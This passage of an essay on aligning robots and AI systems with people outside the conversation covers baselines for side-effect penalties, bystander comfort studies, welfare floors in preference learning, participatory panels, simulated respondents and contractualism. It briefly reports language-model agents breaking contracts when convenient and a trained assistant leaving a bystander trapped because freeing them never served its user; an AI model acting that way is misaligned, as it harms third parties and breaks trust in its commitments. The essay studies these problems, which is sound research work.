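Observations of real pedestrians suggest that even a stationary robot affects the people around it. Agrawal and colleagues filmed two outdoor sites in Germany from above, with no robot, with a stationary robot and with a moving one. Between 26% and 34% of pedestrians avoided the stationary robots, depending on the type of robot. For a four-legged robot, the share was 26% whether it stood still or moved, although people kept slightly further away when it moved (3.41 metres on average, against 3.24). The moving robot therefore diverted hardly any more people than the stationary one, but it may have diverted a quarter of passers-by compared with an empty path. These figures are rough, because the researchers labelled the paths by hand and only 260 of them involved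 a moving robot.

Stopping can also cause trouble. *Walking with Robots*, a video study of cleaning robots at a European airport, discusses the "halting problem", in which a robot stops suddenly for no obvious reason. People nearby then stop too, because they can't tell whether it is giving way, and several of them can get stuck waiting for each other. A robot that treats stopping as harmless will stop like this more often.

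It also matters when the baseline starts. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system that opens a door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A baseline that restarts at every step compares the system with one that does nothing from now on. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the system does nothing, so this baseline gives it no reason to close the door. A baseline that starts before the system acted does give it a reason, because the door would have stayed shut and the vase intact.

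SACSoN resets its baseline at every step to a robot that stops where it is. If the robot has already boxed somebody in, the baseline robot keeps them boxed in too. A baseline fixed at the start avoids this but is harder to compute, because the longer the robot has been moving, the less certain it is where the pedestrian would otherwise be.

The bystander experiments compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random, which produces odd results. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because freeing the bystander never helped the user. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, even though an assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander equally trapped. In the layouts with freezing, a random assistant would presumably freeze the bystander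 now and then too, so a comparison with doing nothing might find more harm than the table shows.

No experiment can establish the right baseline, because the choice depends on what people are entitled to. A pedestrian who has a right to a clear ramp should be able to compare a ramp with the robot on it to an empty one, even if the robot never moves. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice to future work. A developer who can't settle it could at least train with one baseline and report results under several, so that a town could see how much the robot's good record depends on the baseline.

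### People who step aside and people who don't

Even with the right baseline, a change in somebody's path is an imperfect sign of harm. Most people who step around a robot probably forget about it within seconds. Some change course because they like it. In the German recordings, about 8% of pedestrians approached the four-legged robot. The squared gap would penalise the robot both for attracting a curious child and for scaring one away.

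Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had volunteers meet a robot one at a time and then asked how comfortable they had felt. Comfort correlated only moderately with most measures of how the robot and the person moved. The best predictor combined all the measures and had an odds ratio of 3.67. If half of the encounters it flags were uncomfortable, the odds of discomfort would be 1 to 1 among flagged encounters and 1 to 3.67 among the others, so about 21% of the encounters it passes as comfortable would also have been uncomfortable.

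People who don't react may be in the greatest danger. Someone who is looking at a phone or can't see the robot will walk the same way whether it stops or keeps going, so the predicted gap is zero right up to the collision. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) addresses this by marking each simulated pedestrian as aware or unaware of the robot, and the unaware ones don't try to avoid it. Wang and colleagues similarly made their robot invisible to simulated pedestrians. SACSoN relies on its personal-space and collision terms to protect people who don't react, so those terms are essential to the method.

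A person who can't sidestep also produces a small gap. If a younger pedestrian would swerve by half a metre and an older one by ten centimetres because turning quickly is painful, the penalty for disturbing the younger one is 25 times as large, so a robot trained on this penalty alone would learn to pass close to the older person. The personal-space term limits how close the robot passes, but it uses the same 0.45 metres for everybody.

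The penalty could also weaken over time as people form habits around robots. If they learn to keep well away from every robot, including parked ones, their paths will hardly depend on whether the robot stops. The measured disturbance will then fall even though people are more inconvenienced. Developers can guard against this by keeping some recordings from streets without robots, as Agrawal and colleagues did.

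### Faces as unasked feedback

A person's face may show fear even if she doesn't change course, so researchers have tried to use facial reactions as feedback that people give without being asked. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that picked up passengers and sometimes crashed. The participants' pay depended on how well the taxi did, and the researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

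Reading these faces was hard even for people. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the taxi's objects disguised and tried to rank three types of event from best to worst. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best scored 0.57, and one did worse than chance. A trained neural network beat chance on new recordings of the same people. In a small live test with ten new people, the taxi did better than a random policy for nine of them.

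These viewers resembled users more than bystanders, because they wanted the taxi to succeed and had nothing else to look at. A customer and a pedestrian may react to the same fast delivery in opposite ways, and a system that learned to read customers' faces could misread the pedestrian's. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction or frustration.

Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) studied a situation closer to the bystander's in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*. They collected 2,452 webcam videos of 54 people watching clips of humans and robots, most of which showed something going wrong. They then trained three versions of a model to detect from single frames whether the viewer was reacting to a failure. Precision was between 90% and 96% when the training data included other frames of the same people. But two versions did no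 better than chance on people left out of the training data, and the third was correct about 64% of the time.

The 64% figure is the relevant one for a robot on a street, because nearly everyone it passes is new to it. Suppose one pass in 100 upsets somebody, and a detector is right 64% of the time about both upset and untroubled people. Out of 10,000 passes, it flags 64 of the 100 upsetting ones and 3,564 of the other 9,900, so about 98% of its alarms are false. A robot that braked at every alarm would brake on more than a third of its passes and make little progress.

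A detector that weak can still help compare two manoeuvres. If one upsets 1% of people and another upsets 10%, the detector will flag about 36% of passes for the first and 39% for the second. Several thousand recordings of each would be enough to show the difference. This works only if the errors are the same for both manoeuvres, and a detector trained on webcam videos may well make different errors on a pavement. It also won't help people who never react, and Bremers and colleagues found some such people.

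Reactions also fade with repetition. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) recorded 72 users playing a video game with a robot and 40 users being photographed by one. In the video game, users' faces moved less when the robot crossed to their side of the screen during the last two games than during the previous two. In the photography task, the decline was slight. If bystanders respond as these users did, people who meet robots every day will react less visibly than tourists, and a system that treats a calm face as approval will register residents as no longer minding the robots, even if they still do.

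Using faces also creates a privacy problem that path penalties mostly avoid. The participants in all three face studies had agreed to be filmed, and Bremers and colleagues release their raw videos only to researchers who commit to protecting those participants. A delivery robot would have to record and analyse the faces of strangers who had not agreed to this. Cui and colleagues warn that the same technique could help someone infer people's beliefs or make political messages more persuasive. They add that people who know a robot learns from reactions could manipulate it, which might be dangerous in a hospital corridor.

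Movement data can be much less intrusive. Agrawal and colleagues also observed people without recruiting them, but stored only their positions, not identifiable images. A delivery company could do the same and recruit paid participants, including older people and wheelchair users, to report the fear and discomfort that positions don't reveal.

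## Giving absent people weight in the training objective

Rewarding a system for a bystander's empowerment keeps the bystander's options open, but treats every option as equally valuable. A developer who knew what bystanders wanted could put their preferences into the training objective alongside the customer's. Wojtowicz and colleagues have worked out the mathematics of doing so.

### Impact vectors

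Suppose half of a delivery robot's choices are whether to squeeze past a pedestrian or wait, and the other half are whether to drive with its warning light on or off. A preference vector lists how much a person values the close pass and the light, in that order. The customer's vector is (2, 1), because a close pass saves time and the light prevents accidents that would delay lunch. The pedestrian's is (−3, 1). The 2 and the −3 are the customer's gain and the pedestrian's loss in the earlier example, where a close pass frightened the pedestrian.

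The robot's behaviour has a vector too, called its impact:

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z - \tfrac12)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a choice the robot faces in use, $\alpha_z$ is the difference in features between the two options, and $p_z$ is the chance that the robot picks the first option. A robot that always squeezes past scores 1/2 on half of its choices, so the first number in its impact vector is 1/4. That number is −1/4 for a robot that always waits and 0 for one that tosses a coin. The second number describes the light in the same way.

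A person's welfare is the dot product $U = \theta \cdot \psi$ of their preference vector $\theta$ and the robot's impact vector $\psi$. If the robot always squeezes past with its light on, its impact is (1/4, 1/4). The customer gets $2 \times \tfrac14 + 1 \times \tfrac14 = 0.75$, and the pedestrian gets $-3 \times \tfrac14 + 1 \times \tfrac14 = -0.50$. Each would get zero from a robot that tossed a coin for every choice.

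Welfare is linear in the impact vector, although it usually depends on a model's parameters in a complicated way. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the achievable impacts form a convex set, so a developer can find the best one by linear optimisation and add protections as linear constraints. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the robot. Its light stays on under all of them because both people want it on.

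| Rule | Chance of squeezing past | Customer | Pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the customer alone | 100% | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Serve the customer, with no loss to the pedestrian | 67% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Highest total | 0% | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Highest total, with no loss to either | 25% | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Best result for the worst-off person | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

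Wojtowicz and colleagues call the fourth rule harm-bounded alignment. It sets a welfare floor for each person, then maximizes total welfare while keeping everyone at or above their floor. If the floors are set as high as can be met for everyone at once, it becomes the worst-off rule.

They also proved that a floor acts like extra welfare weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In the second row, the floor is equivalent to giving the pedestrian two-thirds of the customer's weight. The robot would always squeeze past if the pedestrian had less weight than that, and always wait if the pedestrian had more.

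In the second row, the robot still squeezes past two times in three, yet the pedestrian counts as unharmed. This is because the warning light makes up for the close passes, and because the baseline is a robot that makes its choices by coin toss. If pedestrians were entitled to a robot that always waits with its light on, their floor would be 1.00 and the robot could never squeeze past. The choice of baseline matters here as much as it does for side-effect penalties.

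Floors can also conflict. In this example, no robot can give both people more than 0.25, so a developer can't promise both of them a higher floor. A developer can always promise everyone at least zero, because the coin-tossing robot meets that floor.

### How one rater's answers affect everyone else

A developer can use the same framework to estimate how total welfare would change if one rater's answer to one question counted slightly more in training. The change is the gap between the rater's preference and the pooled model's, multiplied by how much the question matters for welfare.

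Suppose the pooled model prefers the close pass 88% of the time and an impartial rater prefers it 27% of the time. The rater's preference minus the model's is −0.61. If close passes change total welfare by, say, −0.5, the product of the two numbers is about +0.31. Because the product is positive, giving this rater more weight would make people better off.

Giving a rater's answer slightly more weight in training can raise or lower welfare. Under ordinary RLHF, these effects average to zero across the training data, but individual effects can differ from zero, so some raters can deserve more weight and others less. If the developer had weighted the data to maximise welfare, this effect would be zero for every answer.

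But the second number depends on whose welfare the developer counts. If the developer leaves out pedestrians, more close passes seem to raise welfare, so the number turns positive and, under the formula, the considerate rater should get less weight.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their rules on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The chatbot data came from 2,387 raters. Ordinary RLHF, and even the rule that maximises total welfare, left some of these raters worse off than a model that chose at random would have. Welfare floors prevented this, but higher floors reduced average welfare more. Most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences.

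The estimates of how one person's participation affects another are much less reliable. When the researchers calculated them separately from two random halves of each person's answers, the two sets correlated at only 0.39 for the chatbot data and 0.08 for the trolley problems. The estimates aren't yet reliable enough for a developer to use them to single out individual raters.

The floors protected only people who had rated something, so each of them had a preference vector. Nobody has asked the pedestrian, so in practice the developer doesn't know the −3. If the developer uses zeros for the missing values, the pedestrian appears indifferent to everything. Every robot then satisfies the pedestrian's floor, and the highest total comes from serving the customer alone.

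### Recruiting affected people

The obvious way to get the missing feedback from pedestrians who can answer questions is to ask some of them, and a small sample can be enough. Suppose pedestrians' values for a close pass average −3 with a standard deviation of 3. The average from a random panel of 100 would usually be within 0.6 of the true average, which is close enough to show that the average loss exceeds the customer's gain of 2.

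Small groups need to be recruited separately. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a random panel of 100 pedestrians has a 37% chance of including no wheelchair users.

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project led by Min Kyung Lee, let affected people help design a system that decides where donated food goes. Participants included donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. In the data that Wojtowicz and colleagues reanalysed, 19 people each compared 45 pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as distance, poverty and time since the last donation. WeBuildAI fitted a model to each person's answers, then used Borda count to combine the models' rankings of recipients for each donation. Lee's team found that this approach improved the distribution of food and participants' sense that the procedure was fair.

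The participants mostly agreed about which features were good but differed over how much they mattered. A panel deciding how a robot should behave on a narrow pavement would find it harder to agree, because customers and pedestrians want opposite things from it.

Jury learning gives developers a similar way to choose whose judgement counts. In its field test, practitioners who assembled their own juries changed 14% of a system's verdicts on whether online comments were toxic. This shows that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving priority to the people a harm affects most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it.

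Participants can also write rules instead of rating behaviour. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and was about as capable. A principle such as "consider people who aren't in the conversation" could protect the sister in a family quarrel even if she never took part. But the organisers chose principles with broad support, so they could easily leave out a rule that matters only to wheelchair users.

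How a panel is questioned affects the vector it produces. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) reports that when people had to choose which of two patients would get a kidney, they overwhelmingly chose the one who had one fewer alcoholic drink a week. The preferences they expressed changed when they could decline to choose. A pedestrian panel should therefore be able to answer that two manoeuvres are equally acceptable, or that neither is acceptable.

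### Judging without knowing one's own position

A developer who can't recruit pedestrians can ask the existing raters to judge as if they might turn out to be pedestrians themselves. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, applies the idea to AI by asking what principles people would choose if they didn't know who they were or what they believed.

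Suppose a rater learns that tomorrow she will be either the customer or the pedestrian, with equal chances. If she cares only about herself, a close pass is worth $(2 - 3)/2 = -0.5$ to her, so she prefers a robot that waits. The veil gives her a selfish reason to consider the pedestrian. However, the odds act as welfare weights, so she would choose the close pass if her chance of being the pedestrian were below 40%.

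People also disagree about what to choose behind the veil. The economist John Harsanyi argued for the highest average welfare, which here means a robot that always waits, while Rawls favoured the worst-off, which means one that waits half the time. The experimenters Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of students make this kind of choice about income. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes their procedure for 34 groups of five. Participants ranked several principles, then played four practice rounds in which a random draw assigned them to one of five income classes and they received a dollar for every $10,000 of income. Each group then had to choose a principle without knowing the incomes available.

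Most groups in these experiments chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum. This is closer to harm-bounded alignment than to either philosopher's proposal.

A 2023 study led by Laura Weidinger tested the veil of ignorance with AI. Across five experiments, 2,508 participants chose principles for an AI assistant that helped members of a group. Participants who didn't know their own position in the group chose to have the assistant help the worst-off member more often than those who did.

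The veil can reduce bias, but it can't supply knowledge the rater lacks. If she thinks a close pass harms a pedestrian by 1 unit when the true figure is 3, she will still choose it when she is equally likely to end up in either position. The virtual-reality study of robots passing pedestrians suggests that raters who watch from above are at real risk of this mistake. Letting raters experience both positions before they choose would help, though less so for a position they have never been in, such as living with failing eyesight.

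### Simulating people with language models

A language model can answer as any kind of pedestrian a developer describes, at almost no cost. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) used a language model this way to simulate how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy. A developer could likewise simulate wheelchair users and train a robot on the simulated answers.

Early results from simulating people looked promising. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by Joon Sung Park used interviews and surveys to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched participants' answers to a social survey 86% as well as the participants matched their own earlier answers. Simulations based only on demographics reached 74%.

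In a harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its simulated answers with the participants' real ones in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
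| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Simulations based on the 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than those based on demographics. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. The simulated averages were also off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues point out that asking ten people would give roughly the same error, so a developer might learn as much about the average pedestrian by asking ten pedestrians.

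The problem persists in newer models. In the 12 behavioural studies that Wang, Hunt and colleagues reconstructed, the simulations sometimes reproduced the average effect but barely predicted which people differed from it (the median correlation was 0.028). The simulations couldn't make up for even a 10% shortfall in human participants.

The researchers also tested whether models could reproduce how much American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. The true overestimates ranged from 24 to 38 points on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5.4's estimates were off by about 26 points on average. Correcting the model with 25 human answers reduced the error to about 15 points, and 500 answers reduced it to under 4. Real answers can therefore make simulations useful, but a developer who can collect 500 of them has much less need for a simulation.

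Simulations are better at predicting broad differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a score of 84.3% for predicting the direction of these differences, with half credit for predicting no difference. But the questions came from families of surveys the system had trained on, and few surveys include questions about robots on dropped kerbs.

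Averages can hide the people who most need protection. Suppose that most pedestrians lose 1 unit from a close pass, while those who walk with sticks lose 3. If a model predicts the average loss for everyone, a customer's gain of 2 will seem to justify passing close to anyone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this tendency in simulated personality tests, where the models' answers often stayed close to what people in general would answer. A low average error therefore did not prove that the models had captured an individual.

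### Proxies for animals and future people

Infants, animals and people who don't exist yet can't answer questions, so nobody can check their simulated answers against real ones. Someone has to judge what is good for them from other evidence.

For serious physical harm, that evidence can be very good. In 2021 a team led by the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen tested 18 models of robotic lawnmower on dead hedgehogs. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and some caused extensive injuries. Robotic lawnmowers aren't usually trained on preferences, but a proxy for hedgehogs could use such tests to assign a large penalty to mowing at night, when hedgehogs are active. It would be much harder to say how much a dog minds a robot passing, or whether people in 2080 will prefer cheap deliveries or empty pavements.

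Appointing a proxy can change decisions. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017 by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, groups chose how to divide money, and their choice could leave less for later groups. When one member had the job of speaking for the later groups, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of groups without such a member. The experiment didn't test whether proxies know what future people want, because the later groups wanted only money.

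A proxy's influence also depends on its powers. Until 2010, the canton of Zurich had a lawyer to represent animals in cruelty cases. One holder of the post took an angler to court for spending ten minutes landing a pike, and lost. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't veto their decisions. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one term. A robot company could remove a troublesome proxy much more quietly, so someone outside the company should appoint it.

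The number of future people is also a problem. If everyone who will ever use a pavement counts equally, people alive today will have hardly any weight in the total. Welfare floors avoid this because they protect each person regardless of how many others there are. But they don't determine how a proxy should weigh a small benefit to many future people against a loss to someone now.

### Rules that all affected parties could accept

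The approaches above try to find out what absent people want so that a developer can add it to everyone else's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think alignment shouldn't aim to add up preferences. They propose aligning each type of AI system with norms negotiated by the people it affects. People who disagree about how much a minute of a customer's time is worth might still agree that robots must not stop on ramps.

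This form of contractualism can give some people a veto. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could reasonably reject that preference, so the developer might let them block it. Wheelchair users could have a similar veto over robots that obstruct ramps.

If the parties can't meet, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let a system follow norms the parties would agree on if they could meet. They acknowledge that failure to agree is most dangerous when a system seriously harms outsiders, which is when third parties most need protection. They hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards.

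*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure based on hypothetical agreement. Ideally, a system would choose the arrangement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement, known as the Nash bargaining solution. Because finding it takes a lot of computation, the system should do so only in unusual or important cases and otherwise follow rules that reflect earlier agreements.

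In the robot example, let $x$ be the first number in the impact vector, with the light always on. If both people would get zero without an agreement, the product is

$$\big(2x + \tfrac14\big)\big(-3x + \tfrac14\big).$$

It is largest at $x = -1/48$, where the robot squeezes past 46% of the time. The customer gets 0.21 and the pedestrian 0.31.

The result depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. If the company may already run its robots as it likes, the customer starts with 0.75, the most any robot in the example can provide. No agreement about the robot's behaviour can then make the customer better off, so the customer has no reason to bargain and the pedestrian is left with −0.50. If pedestrians instead start with a right to robots that always wait, they have no reason to bargain. A town therefore can't use mutual benefit to decide who should have the right of way.

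Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule, such as opening an unreachable colleague's protected file. In half of them, breaking the rule helped everyone, including the person it normally protected. In the other half, it gave a small benefit only to the rule-breaker. Models told to apply rules did well on the second group but often failed on the first. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but used the most computing. Models allowed to choose between the two methods were fairly accurate and used less computing than those that always simulated a negotiation.

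The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and in the hard cases the absent person gained from having the rule broken. By contrast, a pedestrian has good reason to refuse a close pass that puts them at risk to save a customer time. The results show that models can recognise when an absent person would probably agree, but they are weaker evidence of how models would divide an unavoidable loss.

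Language-model agents also negotiated worse deals than a simple strategy of gradual concessions, and broke contracts when that was convenient (*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, 2026). A more formal approach, *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), lets each affected party raise reasons for and against an act and then computes a verdict. The framework's logic is easier to inspect, but someone still has to write down the pedestrian's reasons.

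### Whose losses count, and by how much

Each of these methods starts from a list of affected people, and who is on the list can decide the result. Suppose 20,000 customers each gain 2 units from close passes and 100,000 resident pedestrians each lose 0.3. The total gain of 40,000 exceeds the total loss of 30,000, which favors close passes. If the developer also counts 50,000 visitors who each lose 0.3, the total loss rises to 45,000 and the robot should wait.

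A developer can't list everyone at risk in advance, but can use complaints and injury records to add groups such as the bus passengers hurt in Tallinn.

Comparing one person's loss with another's is harder. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's preference vector from how consistently they choose, and consistency isn't the same as welfare. Suppose two pedestrians dislike a close pass equally, but one rejects it 95% of the time and the other, who is easily distracted, rejects it 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives them losses of about 2.9 and 1. If the developer adds these losses together, the attentive pedestrian counts for nearly three times as much as the distracted one.

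Wojtowicz and colleagues include one solution, which is to limit each person's loss to a fraction of the most that person could gain. This avoids comparing people, but it gives the same protection to someone whose best possible gain is a slightly faster lunch as to someone who might avoid a broken hip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone can compare all losses on a single scale, though they accept that some comparisons are clear, such as severe illness against the inconvenience of wearing a mask. Clear cases like this may be enough to justify firm limits on injury, even if nobody can weigh a moment of fear against seconds of waiting.

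### Exaggeration and capture

People who know how their answers will be used may exaggerate. In the table's third row, the robot always waits because the pedestrian's loss of 3 outweighs the customer's gain of 2. If the customer claims a gain of 4, the robot always squeezes past. The customer's true welfare rises from −0.25 to 0.75, while the pedestrian's falls from 1.00 to −0.50. The pedestrian could respond by claiming a loss of 6.

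Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that ordinary RLHF has the same weakness when raters' answers reflect how strongly they feel. The more a rater overstates a preference, the more the rater benefits. A developer can remove this incentive by letting each person vote only for their preferred option and giving every vote a fixed weight. With equal weights, the robot in the example would squeeze past half the time and both people would get 0.25.

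But votes of this kind ignore how much people stand to lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss of welfare has no upper limit, and that the worst cases arise when a few people care greatly about something that most people mildly oppose. On their real data, these votes lost 16% to 42% of the achievable welfare. For serious injuries, a limit based on medical records is safer than either approach because it doesn't depend on what anyone claims.

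Whoever runs the process can distort it too. A robot company could choose agreeable panellists, or reword a simulated pedestrian's instructions until the answers suited the company. An independent body could make this harder by recruiting the panel and publishing the questions put to it. That body could also ask a few dozen pedestrians who weren't on the panel whether the panel's answers match their own.

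### Having a say

Even a perfectly accurate preference vector doesn't resolve the complaint about domination, because the company could still halve the pedestrian's weight next year. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but don't say who should set them.

In Coyne's terms, an accurate panel supplies evidence, and it has authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by it. A simulated pedestrian can't have authority, because the company can switch it off or replace it. Levine and colleagues suggest having AI systems argue on behalf of different parties, with a human committee accepting or rejecting the outcome before anyone trains on it. If pedestrians sat on that committee and could reject a result, they would have real control even though software had done most of the arguing.

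A town could also let a panel of residents set the floors and leave the company to work out how its robots can meet them. The residents would decide, for example, that no group may face more than a certain risk of injury. They are well placed to make that judgement about fairness. They would need the same regular reports and the same power to suspend the service as a council that issues permits, but they wouldn't need to understand impact vectors.
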